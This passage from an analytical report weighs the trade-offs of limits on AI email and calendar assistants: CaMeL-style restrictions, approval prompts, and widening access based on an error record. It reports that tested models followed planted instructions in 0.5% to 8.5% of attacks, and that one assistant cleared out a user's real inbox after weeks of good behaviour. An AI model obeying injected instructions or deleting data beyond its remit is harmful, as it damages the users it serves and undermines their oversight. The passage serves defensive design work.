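A better model could help by working well within strict limits or by making those limits unnecessary. The evidence for the first is fairly good. In the AgentDojo results above, GPT-4.1 lost about 40 points with CaMeL and GPT-5.5 lost about 13. The trend is uneven, though. On a separate set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, Claude Fable 5 lost 21.4 points with CaMeL, while GPT-4.1 lost 16.9.

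Some of the lost usefulness comes from the system's design rather than the model. *Kaer* (2026) tested a system that makes a new plan only when a step fails. With GPT-5.6 Terra, six tasks remained mostly unsolved, and the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol did little better on them. In one kind of failure, the first plan left out some of the sources it needed, but no step returned an error, so the system never replanned. Its failure messages also leave out details that an attacker might have written, so even a stronger planner can lack the facts it needs to repair a plan.

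There is less reason to think that better models make limits unnecessary. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a test by Gray Swan with 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models. Every model followed planted instructions, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. AuthorizationBench showed that more reasoning does not reliably keep a model within its task either.

If strict limits reduce a strong model's usefulness less than a weak model's, people have more reason to keep them. A 7-point drop in task completion is easier to justify in exchange for protection than a 40-point drop. The exception is open-ended work, where the limits block steps that the task turns out to need.

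### Whether drafting is most of the work

People who favour proposals often argue that requiring approval loses little usefulness, because finding, comparing and writing take most of the time and approval is only a click. Kolluri and colleagues' figures partly support this. GPT-5 completed 72.3% of the tasks when it had to ask before every consequential call, and would have completed 63.2% if each task allowed only one approval. So about seven in eight of its successes needed at most one approval. To reply to the clinic, for example, the assistant finds the email, checks Friday afternoon and writes the reply, and the person reads three sentences.

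The argument is weaker for the overdue tasks. Proposing to tick off 12 tasks takes the assistant almost no time, but the person still has to work out which ones they have finished, which is the real work. For the smallest changes, approval can even take longer than making the change by hand. Ticking off "buy milk" takes a second or two, while the people in Yan's study who approved every action needed about eight seconds per prompt.

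Repeated jobs lose the most usefulness when a person must approve each change. Spark's booking spreadsheet is useful because it fills in automatically, and a person who had to approve each row might as well copy the details by hand. Decluttering an inbox could produce hundreds of proposals, enough to cause approval fatigue.

A count of clicks also leaves out time spent waiting. If the clinic answers the reply by offering a different time, the assistant needs a second approval, and each round can take a day. Kolluri and colleagues assume in their approval figures that someone is always there to answer.

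Greze estimates that AI touches only 10% to 20% of the tedious part of an office worker's job. This is a guess, but he sells an assistant, so he has little reason to understate it. If he is right, the choice between propose and write access currently matters less than the work that assistants can't yet do with either.

### Widening access one operation at a time

A person can start with one level of access and change it later. In CBS News' *Why Google's Gemini Spark AI agent could be a game changer*, Clarence Lee, a tech entrepreneur and visiting lecturer at Cornell, compares an AI agent to a newly hired assistant, whom people try out before handing over a credit card. He suggests starting with email drafts or a grocery list.

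A human assistant who handles small errands well has probably shown some general judgment, but Summer Yue's AI assistant behaved well for weeks on a small inbox and then cleared out her real one. An AI assistant's good record is evidence about the same kind of operation on the same scale. Access should therefore widen one kind of operation at a time, for instance from reading the task list to ticking off a single task, and later to postponing several at once. Google's scopes can't express such steps, but the committing program can apply some kinds of proposal automatically and hold the others for the person to approve.

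The ask-or-act rule gives a way to decide how long the record should be. With an 8-second question and a person who catches 60% of mistakes, asking stops being worthwhile once the error rate falls below 8 / (0.6 × L), where L is the loss from a mistake in seconds. If the assistant has made no errors in n proposals, the true error rate is probably below 3/n, at 95% confidence. Setting the two equal gives the number of correct proposals needed:

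| Operation | Assumed loss from a mistake | Error rate at which asking stops paying | Correct proposals in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tick off one task | 2 minutes | 11% | About 27 |
| Move an event, with good undo | About 10 minutes | 2.3% | About 130 |
| Move an event, without undo | 30 minutes | 0.74% | About 400 |

The losses are illustrative, but the rows differ widely in how long it would take to collect enough proposals. Someone who ticks off five tasks a day could let the assistant do it alone within a week. Someone who moves two events a week would need more than a year to collect 130 proposals and nearly four years to collect 400, by which time the model would have changed several times. The count should restart with each new model, because its errors may differ.

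For rare operations, the person needs other evidence. A developer could run the assistant on last year's mail and calendar and compare its proposals with the changes the person actually made, or pool results from many users who allow it. A good undo button also helps, since it cuts the required record by two thirds in this example.

Accepted proposals can be wrong. People in Yan's study approved at least 40% of the unrequested actions they saw, so an assistant with a careless reviewer could look perfect if judged by approvals alone. The program should also count changes that the person later reversed or corrected, and the person should check a random sample against the original emails. For the electricity bill, the person would open the receipt and read the date.

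An assistant's clean record can't justify letting it send information to outsiders, because attacks don't come at a steady rate that the person could measure. Handling four hundred harmless emails correctly is almost no evidence of how the assistant will handle one that contains a planted instruction. The justification has to come from limits on what the tool can do. If the tool can only send the clinic a fixed sentence accepting an appointment the clinic has already offered, an attacker can't use it to extract private data, but could still make it accept an appointment the person doesn't want.
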